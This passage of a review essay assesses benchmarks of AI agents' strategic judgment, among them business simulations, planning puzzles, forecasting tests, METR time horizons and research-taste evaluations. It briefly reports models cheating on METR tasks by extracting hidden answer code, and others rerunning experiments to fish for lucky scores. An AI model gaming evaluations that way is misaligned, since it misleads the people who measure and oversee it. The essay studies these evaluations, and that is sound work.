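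Nobody knows how far the best agents are from the best possible plan. Chen and colleagues estimate that a company could finish with about $2.2 billion, but they stress that no one has shown how. Their estimate ignores cash flow. It assumes that the company starts ten research projects on the first day, costing $9.2 million in total, when it has only $1 million. Most of the gap between $27.8 million and $2.2 billion may therefore be unreachable, and the gap does not measure how far the agents' strategy falls short.

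### What three runs can support

Three runs are enough to show that a model is erratic. Opus 4.8 made $27.8 million in one run and less than $1 million in each of the other two, all in the same market. Every run used the same random seed, the number from which the simulator generates its chance events, which means that much of the variation must come from the model's own choices.

Three runs are too few to rank the models reliably. A model that goes bankrupt half the time will survive all three runs one time in eight. Ranking models by their best run also rewards risky strategies, since a model that usually fails but occasionally makes a fortune can beat one that earns a steady profit. Results from one simulated market may not hold in another, where different customers might be worth pursuing. More runs would have been affordable, as the best run of Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 cost only about $200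 in model fees.

The study also predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which have both made large gains elsewhere, so its scores are out of date as a measure of the best agents.

### What went with success

Chen and colleagues looked for habits that distinguished the strongest models from the rest. The better models spent more of their advertising money on the best channel for each customer group. Most of the others spent less than 20 per cent on it, the share expected from choosing among the five channels at random. The better models also forecast their cash four weeks ahead more accurately. They were quicker to mention competitors in their files after a rival's first improvement, and they used the word "if" more often in their notes, which Chen and colleagues treat as a sign of planning.

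The two word counts are crude. An agent can write "competitor" without doing anything about one, and longer notes will use "if" more often. Choosing the right advertising channel is a more convincing cause of success, because it brings in more customers for the same money. But it is mainly a tactical skill, since the aim is fixed and the sales records soon show which channel works. None of the four measures covers choosing which customers to serve. A generally stronger model would probably also do better on all four, so the comparison cannot show which ability earned the money.

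Experiments with the simulator are more informative. When Chen and colleagues weakened or removed the rivals, the models did much better, so the changing market is part of the difficulty. When they cut the simulation to 50 days and told the agents, only GPT-5.5 made a profit. They conclude that most models are weak at coordinating decisions even towards a short-term goal. But the short version leaves little time for investments to pay off. In its best long run, Fable 5 was down to $626,000 on day 30, before its growth began. An agent with 50 days may do best by spending very little, which is a different problem from building a company.

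The scoring rule, which counts only cash on the last day, also produces some odd strategies. In its best run, Opus 4.8 gained many customers early, then cut its spending and had no customers left by the middle of the simulation. It still finished with the most money in the main results. The strategy may have been sensible under this scoring rule, but few owners would want their company run that way.

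### Keeping to a course and choosing one

Claude Opus 4.7 acted coherently in CEO-Bench but showed poor strategic judgment. Its notes show a policy of cutting costs after every setback, which it followed consistently for 500 days. It never went bankrupt, but its best run ended with $390,000, less than half of what it started with.

On Vending-Bench 2 the same model came third. Stock for a vending machine sells within days, so a cautious owner can grow by reinvesting small profits. NovaMind, by contrast, has to spend heavily before it earns much, so a cautious owner slowly runs out of money. The two tests also rank other models differently. On Vending-Bench 2, Opus 4.7 beats GPT-5.5, which beats Fable 5 (about $5,700 on average). In CEO-Bench, ranked by best runs, GPT-5.5 comes first and Opus 4.7 last. Three models are too few to establish a correlation, but one would expect more similar rankings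 if both tests measured the same general ability to run a business.

Low scores in CEO-Bench can still come from a lack of coherence. At the start of each simulated week, the harness clears the agent's history and leaves only its instructions and a file of notes, so the agent loses any plan it didn't write down. An agent with good judgment and poor notes could look like a bad strategist. Models also took fewer actions and made less money when they worked through Claude Code or Codex, two harnesses built for programming.

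Testers could use the script to separate the two abilities. Each model would study the market, choose one of the script's 24 combinations of prices, customers and spending, and then leave the script to run the company. Every model would have the same executor, as in the Civilization V study, and none could fail by forgetting its plan. Chen and colleagues have already run all 24 combinations, so testers could calculate a model's exact strategic shortfall by subtracting the result of its choice from the best result, though only for these 24 plans.

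### Other simulated businesses

The three tests described so far differ in what they ask of an agent:

| Test | Aim given to the agent | What changes | What it cannot undo | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | Run the business profitably | Weather and season | Money spent on stock | One person, for five hours |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Largest bank balance after a year | Also suppliers and deliveries | Money spent on stock | An estimate of $63,000 |
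| CEO-Bench | Most cash after 500 days | Tastes, rivals and the economy | Money spent on growth and research | A script that made $15.76 million |

Few single decisions in these simulations are irreversible. An agent can change its prices tomorrow or its advertising next week, and mistakes do permanent damage mainly by using up money. The designers also choose both the aim and the line of business. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, by contrast, models think up their own businesses and try to sell to real customers.

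Back Bay Battery, the teaching simulation on which Allen and McDonald tested 34 models, centers on one hard choice: how to divide a research budget between an established battery and a newer technology that may replace it. The benefit of that spending comes years later. Allen and McDonald also separate tactical from strategic errors, which gives more information about judgment than a final balance does. The weakness is that business schools use the simulation to teach a well-known lesson about companies that neglect new technology, so a model may be applying that lesson from its training data.

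YC-Bench is closer to CEO-Bench. SuanNi's *How Top AI Models Survived a Year‑Long Virtual Startup Simulation* reports that it gives an agent $200,000, eight employees and a simulated year, and that only three of 12 models ended the year with a profit. That is about as harsh as the CEO-Bench result, but a count of profitable companies cannot show whether the other models made bad decisions or lost track of what they were doing.

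The best model in MerchantBench finished with 27.3 per cent of the assets that human players accumulated. This is better evidence of a shortfall than a comparison with an estimate, such as Andon Labs' $63,000, because people actually achieved the result the model is measured against.

FM-Bench puts an agent in charge of a football club for 20 in-game years, much longer than the other simulations. The extra length makes it a harder test of coherence, but not necessarily of judgment, since picking the best available team each week is tactical no matter how many seasons the agent does it. Selling a star striker to pay for a youth academy is a strategic decision, because the manager accepts several worse seasons in the hope of better ones later, and may lose the job before the first graduates are old enough to play. To test judgment, researchers would need to examine such decisions separately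 from the club's results.

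## Planning puzzles and forecasting questions

Running a simulated company takes many skills, so when an agent fails, it is hard to tell which skill it lacked. Planning puzzles and forecasting questions are much narrower tests. In a planning benchmark, a model is given rules and a goal and must find a sequence of steps that reaches the goal. In a forecasting benchmark, the model estimates how likely an event is before the outcome is known, but never has to act on the estimate. Strategic judgment requires working out which steps depend on which and judging what is likely to happen, so each kind of test covers part of it.

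### Stacking blocks under other names

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) puts puzzles of the kind used in competitions for planning programs into plain English. In one of them, Blocksworld, a hand stacks coloured blocks on a table. It can hold only one block at a time and cannot lift a block that has another on top.

In one problem, the red block is on the blue one and the yellow block is on the orange one. The aim is to get the orange block onto the red one. The yellow block is in the way, so the hand has to move it first. Nothing is on top of the red block, so it can stay where it is. The shortest plan has four steps:

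| Step | Blocksworld | The same step in disguise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack yellow from orange | Feast object d from object c |
| 2 | Put down yellow | Succumb object d |
| 3 | Pick up orange | Attack object c |
| 4 | Stack orange on red | Overcome object c from object a |

GPT-4 took six steps because it needlessly moved the red block off the blue one. The plan still passed the main test, which accepts any plan that works. GPT-4 gave the same six steps on another PlanBench test, which requires the fastest plan.

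The right-hand column comes from Mystery Blocksworld, which is the same puzzle described in misleading words, such as "craves" for "is on top of". The change doesn't affect a conventional planning program, which uses only the logic of the rules, but a model that relies on what it has read about blocks can no longer do so.

GPT-4 solved 34 per cent of 600 ordinary problems but only 4 per cent of the disguised ones, and 2 per cent when random strings replaced the words. By September 2024, according to *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), OpenAI's o1 could solve 37 per cent of the random-string problems, taking nearly two minutes on each. A conventional planner solved all of them, taking about a quarter of a second on each.

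Models have since almost mastered PlanBench. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97 per cent on four of its problem sets, including Mystery Blocksworld. But PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp wrote 360 much harder problems of eight kinds, some with hundreds of blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, and the best conventional planner solved 234. When random strings replaced the names in the problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. It often recognised four of the eight kinds despite the random names, but did nearly as well on the four it never recognised.

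### A trip within a budget

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a more everyday task. The model receives a request for a trip of three, five or seven days and has to choose transport, lodging, restaurants and sights.

In an invented example, an agent has to plan a three-day trip for two people with a dog, who want to spend at most $900 and not fly. Driving costs $150. The cheapest flat is $100 a night, but its minimum stay is three nights and they need only two. The next is $130 a night but doesn't allow pets. The third is $240 a night and allows both pets and two-night stays, which leaves $270 for food. If the restaurants the agent picked come to $300, it has to find cheaper ones, and it cannot use the same one twice.

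The agent looks all this up with six search tools, in a database of about four million records. The plan passes only if it meets every condition, so an agent that met each of ten independent conditions 90 per cent of the time would pass on only 35 per cent of trips. In early 2024, GPT-4 passed on 0.6 per cent and the other models on none, although graduate students had written a valid plan for each of the 1,225 requests. That result is nearly three years old and is no guide to current models.

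### What a full score would show

A perfect score on these tests would be evidence of good search and careful bookkeeping in a known world. The model has to track every block or dollar, detect when one choice rules out another, and backtrack from dead ends. An agent that could not do this would be a poor strategist. But the tests are tactical by the definitions used here, however long the plan, because the designers supply the aim, the prompt or database contains the relevant facts, and a program can check the answer immediately.

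Some of the puzzles hardly require a choice between approaches. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often solved Blocksworld by putting every block on the table and building the stacks from scratch. This method always works, so the model can write a very long plan without comparing approaches.

PlanBench also has a test in which something goes wrong halfway through and the model needs a new plan, but the change is stated in the prompt, so the model does not have to notice it. In the Civilization VI games, agents lost partly because they failed to look. TravelPlanner does not test whether a model can decide if a trip is worth taking or how much to spend on it, because the person who wrote the request has already decided both.

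### Is step-by-step reasoning planning?

Some researchers doubt that models plan even in a known world. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that step-by-step reasoning amounts to choosing whatever looks best at each step. For example, an agent might face two doors, where the left one looks better but leads to an empty room and the right one leads to a prize. An agent that chooses by looks misses the whole prize. Keeping several options open helps only until there are more attractive decoys than the agent can keep. Looking one step past each door solves the problem. Wang and colleagues prove a general version of each of these points.

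The proofs concern the worst case, in which the first step looks misleadingly good or bad. Training can make a model's initial evaluations much more reliable. KataGo's network was competitive with top Go professionals without any search, because its initial evaluation of a move already reflected how such games tend to end. The proofs therefore cannot show that a particular model is short-sighted. The experiments meant to show this mainly use LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, which answered questions by following links through a database of facts. The short-sighted method did as well as one that looked ahead when the researchers forced a correct first step, and every method failed when they forced a bad one, so most of the failures evidently came from the first choice.

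In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence from a board game. They had 27 models play four-in-a-row and analysed what 14 of them wrote before each move. These 14 models looked about two moves ahead on average, counting both players' moves, compared with an estimated four to six for people. The models also seemed to ignore the longer lines of play they wrote out. A formula based only on the position right after each candidate move predicted their choices better than one based on the whole written analysis. The 14 were open models whose full reasoning anyone can read, so the result may not hold for the best commercial ones. It is still a reason not to judge a model's planning by the plans it writes, as were the neglected diaries in Civilization VI.

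Planning may also be more than one ability. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 small open models 1,040 questions about planning puzzles. Two abilities explained the pattern of right and wrong answers better than one. The first is checking whether an action is possible now and what it would change. The second is seeing whether a goal can be reached and what has to happen on the way. The best-fitting statistical model multiplies two probabilities, one for each ability, to get the chance of a right answer. A language model with a probability of 0.9 for the first ability and 0.2 for the second would be right 18 per cent of the time, and perfecting the first would raise that only to 20 per cent.

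Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but barely affected the second. The two abilities resemble finding good moves and seeing where they lead. Both operate under fixed rules and a stated aim, however, so the second is still well short of strategic judgment. The largest models in the study had 27 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the strongest models have the same weakness.

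*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) looks for a plan in a model's internal state before the model starts to write. On most tasks, that state hardly predicted how long the model's reasoning would be. This is weak evidence against planning, since a person can have a sound approach to a problem without knowing how many steps it will take.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster faces something that planning puzzles leave out, which is not knowing what will happen. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. Suppose a model gives an 80 per cent chance that a central bank will cut interest rates by June, and a 30 per cent chance that a certain company will go public by then. The bank cuts rates and the company stays private. Counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, the score is the average squared error:

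[(0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)²] / 2 = (0.04 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.065

Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. If the model had given the company a 90 per cent chance, its score would have been 0.425, because squaring penalises confident errors heavily.

*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced the best-known benchmark of this kind. It uses only questions that are still open when the model answers, so the answers cannot be in the training data. Some questions come from prediction markets, and a program generates the rest from data such as share prices. The public leaderboard now uses a Brier Index, which Epoch AI describes as a scale where a perfect forecast scores 100 per cent and an uninformed guess scores 50 per cent.

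### Level with the experts

ForecastBench compares AI models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap had nearly closed by July 2026. The top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. On market questions alone, Cassi AI's system ranked above the superforecasters.

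However, the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the institute extrapolates from these to compare superforecasters with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters also worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally do better in teams. Good Judgment supplies human forecasts to clients, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is sound. It also suspects that some systems copy the market. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown.

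The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids both problems by recruiting professional forecasters for each tournament and hiding their answers from the bots. In its latest results, published on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot, but the two teams now score about the same.

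### What a good probability leaves open

These results are impressive, but other people wrote the questions. The standard prompt that Metaculus gives its own bots contains the question, the background, the exact conditions for a yes answer and a summary of the news, whereas a strategist first has to work out which question to ask. The agent that lost to France in Civilization VI might have given an excellent estimate of the chance of a French cultural victory if someone had asked for one a hundred turns earlier.

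Decisions also require conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if the agent does one thing rather than another. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead, because it may not show what the action itself causes. For example, companies often cut prices because they are already losing customers, so sales may fall after a price cut even when the cut helps. To isolate the effect of an action, the institute is using the game FreeCiv, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

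Forecasting is also least reliable when the situation is changing. The Metaculus prompt includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, which is sound advice for most questions. But Alexander notes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. One of his examples is from the summer of 2026, when they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year. Errors in the same direction every year suggest that the forecasters' model is wrong, whereas a single miss could be bad luck.

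Under deep uncertainty, people may have to make decisions without reliable probabilities. A forecaster with an excellent record on next quarter's events may have no useful estimate of demand for a new kind of product. A company considering the product can still choose a plan that is easy to change, or wait for more information. Brier scores don't measure the ability to find such options, and a question that takes ten years to resolve is settled too late to help anyone choose between today's models.

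### Would high scores on both be enough?

An agent could make strategic decisions by listing its possible plans, forecasting the result of each and choosing the best. One could reasonably argue that this takes only planning and forecasting skill, but the agent would also have to think of the plans, decide what counts as a good result, notice when the list needs revising and forecast the effects of plans that nobody has tried. Planning benchmarks supply the possible actions and the aim, and forecasting benchmarks supply the questions, so an agent could get full marks on both without doing any of this.

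High scores on planning puzzles and forecasting questions might still predict good strategy, but no published study appears to have correlated either kind of score with results in long simulations. The nearest evidence is from CEO-Bench, where Chen and colleagues compared the cash forecasts of five models. The two models that forecast best also did best on the benchmark, though general ability could explain both results.

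Two models did well on tests of planning or forecasting but failed in CEO-Bench. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97 per cent on the PlanBench problems but went bankrupt in all three of its CEO-Bench runs. Grok 4.20 also went bankrupt in all three of its runs, lasting 36 days on average. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that a preview version of Grok 4.20 scored 0.102 on ForecastBench, close to the best models of the time. But in CEO-Bench, Grok 4.20 was one of the three models whose cash forecasts were much less accurate than the others', so its skill with public questions did not carry over to its own company's finances. Either model may have failed through poor bookkeeping rather than poor judgment, and neither case shows how a model that excelled at both planning and forecasting would do.

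## Task length and research judgment

A model can finish a planning puzzle or a forecast in minutes. The best-known measure of longer work is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks (2025)* introduced the measure to express what models can do in terms of human work, because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear.

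### Reading the curve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve that predicts its chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. One way to write the curve is

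chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and k is 1 (the figures are invented). It has an even chance on a two-hour task. On a 30-minute task t/h is a quarter, so the chance is 1/1.25, or 80 per cent. On an eight-hour task it is 1/5, or 20 per cent. Somebody who needs the agent to succeed four times in five should therefore think of it as a half-hour model.

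The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

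The fitted curve can also differ from the results near the horizon. *How to game the METR plot* cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon METR put at 59 minutes although it succeeded on almost 60 per cent of tasks lasting one to two hours. It solved none of the tasks lasting two to four hours, and those failures lowered the whole curve.

### Why length came to stand for agency

METR counts a task as long only if it is hard to split up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. METR's typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. An agent that can do this keeps track of its work, recovers from mistakes and carries on without help, which is much of what people mean by agency. Hours are also easier to understand than points on an index.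 According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project called METR's measure the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

But METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. Even the long ones mostly test tactical skill, as ten hours of small software repairs would. Agents need some judgment to choose an approach, but the time horizon doesn't measure that choice separately. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it.

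Task length is an uneven measure even of tactical difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans two to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Difficulty also depends on the kind of task. In January, METR (2026) noted that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. A model can therefore fail a short task for reasons unrelated to planning.

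### The November 2026 update

By this year the best models had become too capable for the test to measure reliably. METR (2026) had increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 at the start of the year, but only 31 of them were estimated to take people eight hours or more. In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November it published a new assessment by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original set, and more open-ended ones.

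The trend continues on tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow tenfold in a year. The original paper found a doubling time of seven months, according to a review on emptysqua.re.

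Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. In one, they designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use, and METR's staff judged none of these evaluations useful. In another, they scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But models have made some progress on evaluation design. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026), METR considers some newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", while models were "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

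Designing an evaluation and rating an argument call for different kinds of judgment. Someone who designs an evaluation must decide what is worth measuring and what a result would prove, and may not find out for months whether those choices were good. That is close to strategic judgment, although METR still set the general aim. Rating an argument doesn't commit anyone to a course of action, so a model could be good at it and still be poor at choosing a direction, or the reverse.

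In an earlier test, in June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But on a separate, open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Five months later, METR (2026) described Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step above Fable 5.1, but specifically on verifiable tasks.

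### How far to trust the horizons

METR acknowledges that most of the human times in the new set are estimates and that it has too few judgment tasks to predict how fast models will improve at them. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, told MIT Technology Review that judgment tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked METR's earlier data to allow for failed human attempts and differences between people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same error applied to a horizon of 40 hours, the true figure could be between 17 and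 92 hours.

Exploits are a separate problem. METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. It detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. An agent that finds the answer this way can quickly finish a task that would take a person 20 hours.

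The sharpest criticism concerns real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. According to Faisal, Naam's figures at an 80 per cent success rate are an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizons are roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times longer.

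Naam's comparison is good evidence that METR's horizon is not the length of job one can give an agent at work. It is weaker evidence that agents have poor judgment, because the two sets of times come from different people. METR times people who are new to the task, and says that a new hire or a freelancer could do its two-hour tasks in two hours. An engineer who knows the project may need 16 minutes for something that would take a newcomer a whole day. Some of the 33-fold gap may therefore come from project knowledge that the agent hasn't been given.

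Epoch AI's tests of models on its own staff's work have the same ambiguity. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six current models on real tasks from the organisation. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that lead its general capabilities index. So a high general score doesn't guarantee acceptable work, but a new employee might also fail with the same instructions and files and nobody to ask. Paying a few capable freelancers to do the same tasks from the same material would show how much of the shortfall comes from missing context.

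### Rediscovering a discovery

Research projects test the choice of direction, because the researcher has to think of something that might work before there is anything to carry out. Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether a model can do a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its early results. The testers chose a recent paper that the models had never seen, which introduced SDPO, a technique for training a language model on its own previous mistakes. They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access, and asked each to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one.

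Neither model's method came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gains, but it made training much slower and seems to have copied earlier methods. That figure fell to 15 per cent after the testers adjusted for speed and excluded illegitimate gains. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until a run scored better by chance, and Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

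Epoch AI's follow-up tests help separate bad ideas from bad execution because they come close to giving the agent a good plan. Execution was evidently part of the problem, since Fable 5 didn't match the SDPO paper's score even when the testers gave it the paper's text. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which were probably trained on the paper, didn't match the score either.

Fable 5.1's attempt shows why tactical skill and strategic judgment are hard to separate. The model began to implement SDPO, which works, but gave up after several discouraging experiments. If its code was faulty, a failure of execution looked like a reason to change course, but if the code was sound, the model abandoned a good direction too early. A tester could find out which happened by running a correct implementation and showing the model the early results. All of this concerns a single paper, and other discoveries may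 be easier or harder to rediscover.

An older model did similarly poorly on ResearchGym, another test of whole projects. An agent running GPT-5, which is more than a year old, beat the baselines in one of 15 runs. If the runs were independent, that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 32 per cent.

### Better direction or more attempts?

Since agents can work for days, testers have also begun to examine what agents gain from the extra time. EdgeBench plots an agent's score against its hours of interaction with a task. The curve can rise because the agent is learning from its attempts or simply because it is making more of them. Suppose every attempt takes an hour and has the same 10 per cent chance of producing a good solution, and the agent keeps its best result. Its chance of having a good solution is 10 per cent after one hour, 65 per cent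 after ten and 88 per cent after 20.

If an agent scores higher in one 20-hour run than in the best of 20 separate one-hour runs, it has used what it learned during the run. That learning might still be tactical, such as remembering which command crashed. It would be evidence of better strategic judgment if the agent dropped an approach with limited potential while its score was still rising slowly, and accepted a temporarily lower score to start on another.

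### What research taste means

Researchers call the ability to choose well in science "research taste". Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, define it as deciding which problems are worth solving, which experiments are worth running and what to conclude from the results. Their test supplies the problem, so it covers only the choice of experiments and the conclusions drawn from them.

TasteVal uses the same idea as the Civilization V study. The model being tested, called the Researcher, designs and interprets experiments but never writes code. A fixed Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, implements every experiment and reports the outcome. The test has eight unpublished problems in AI development, such as selecting training data, and each run gets 40 hours on one high-end processor. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who used the same Coder, and took the best human attempt at each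 problem as the baseline.

The main measure is the computing time the Researcher needs to reach a given score. If the expert reached that score in 40 hours and a model reaches it in 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Final scores, regardless of the time taken, have doubled only about every 15 months.

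Separating the roles does not seem to have distorted the results much. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 as a Researcher and 0.80 when it also wrote the code, a difference that could easily be due to chance. TasteVal is therefore good evidence that the best models can direct a series of experiments at least as efficiently as an expert, if somebody has already picked the problem and results come back within hours. Much of this ability is tactical skill, since the Researcher also sees a score after each submission.

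Both models did worse when Jaffe and Sherburn took the score away. In this version of four of the problems, the Researcher knew that a hidden score existed but not how the testers calculated it. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Four problems are too few to rule out chance, and the human experts did not try this version, so nobody knows whether their performance would have dropped as much. Both models sensibly built their own tests, but Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the hidden score poorly.

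TasteVal also tested for originality. Jaffe and Sherburn found no invented components, meaning ones that did not exist in the literature, among 540 of the models' official submissions or among the human submissions. Of the human submissions, 72 per cent combined known methods, 20 per cent tuned an existing one and 8 per cent modified a component. Evidently the problems didn't require invention, or 40 hours was too short for it, so the absence of new ideas does not distinguish the models from the experts.

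The experts were better at deciding whether a result was real. The strongest ones used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Fable 5 and Sol exploited the same weakness in InnovationEval, where they repeated a run and got a better score by chance.

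### Choosing the question

Two newer tests cover the part of taste that TasteVal leaves out. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the literature of four research areas as it stood in 2025 and had them propose what to do next. It then compared more than 90,000 proposals with papers published in 2026. The models matched the research community well on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

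In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found nearly the opposite in political economy. On their test, SnyderBench, the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

The disagreement may come from what each test rewards. IdeaTaste rewards proposals that resemble what people went on to do. A model could match the broad directions by following trends, since anyone who reads the 2025 literature can see which topics are growing. A brilliant approach that nobody pursued would count against the model. SnyderBench compares quality, and sets a very high standard for questions by using a scholar known for choosing good ones. Most human researchers would also fail to pick better questions than a leader in their field. Neither test checks what a proposal leads to, which is how research communities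 eventually find out who had good taste.

### Ability, training or grading?

Models do better on long tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones, for several possible reasons. Judgment may be a distinct ability that does not improve much when a model gets better at code. Or the gap may come from training. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics because a program can check the results. It is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm, as with a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's account of the METR update. Part of the gap may also be an illusion, because the people who grade open-ended work disagree with one another.

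Noisy grading is a limited explanation for the results. If METR's staff made random errors in rating the evaluations, some bad ones should have passed by luck, yet none did. Random errors also don't systematically push one group's average below another's. A consistent bias could, for example if graders recognise AI writing and dislike it. Noise matters more when a model scores arguments and human ratings are the answer key. If two equally good graders correlate at only 0.5 because each makes independent errors, a perfect judge would correlate at only about 0.71 with either of them. If the people in the comparison share the graders' training and tastes, they may also agree with the key for reasons other than being right.

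Testers can check for this easily by mixing human and AI work, hiding which is which, having several people grade each piece, and reporting how far the graders agree. Using models as graders would not solve the problem, since somebody would have to check the models. The research institute Ai2 has released a benchmark for part of that job. Wiggers (2026) describes it in *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* as a test of how reliably language models evaluate novelty.

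The explanations from ability and from training are harder to separate because both can be true. Tactical skill and strategic judgment may be distinct abilities that improve at different rates because training focuses on checkable tasks. TasteVal multipliers rose about 85-fold from GPT-4 to Opus 5.5, which is evidence against the idea that no kind of judgment improves as coding does. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that this rise may be a by-product of general progress, since developers may not yet be training for the judgment TasteVal measures. But that kind of judgment has the fastest feedback, so the explanation from training would also predict that it improves the most.

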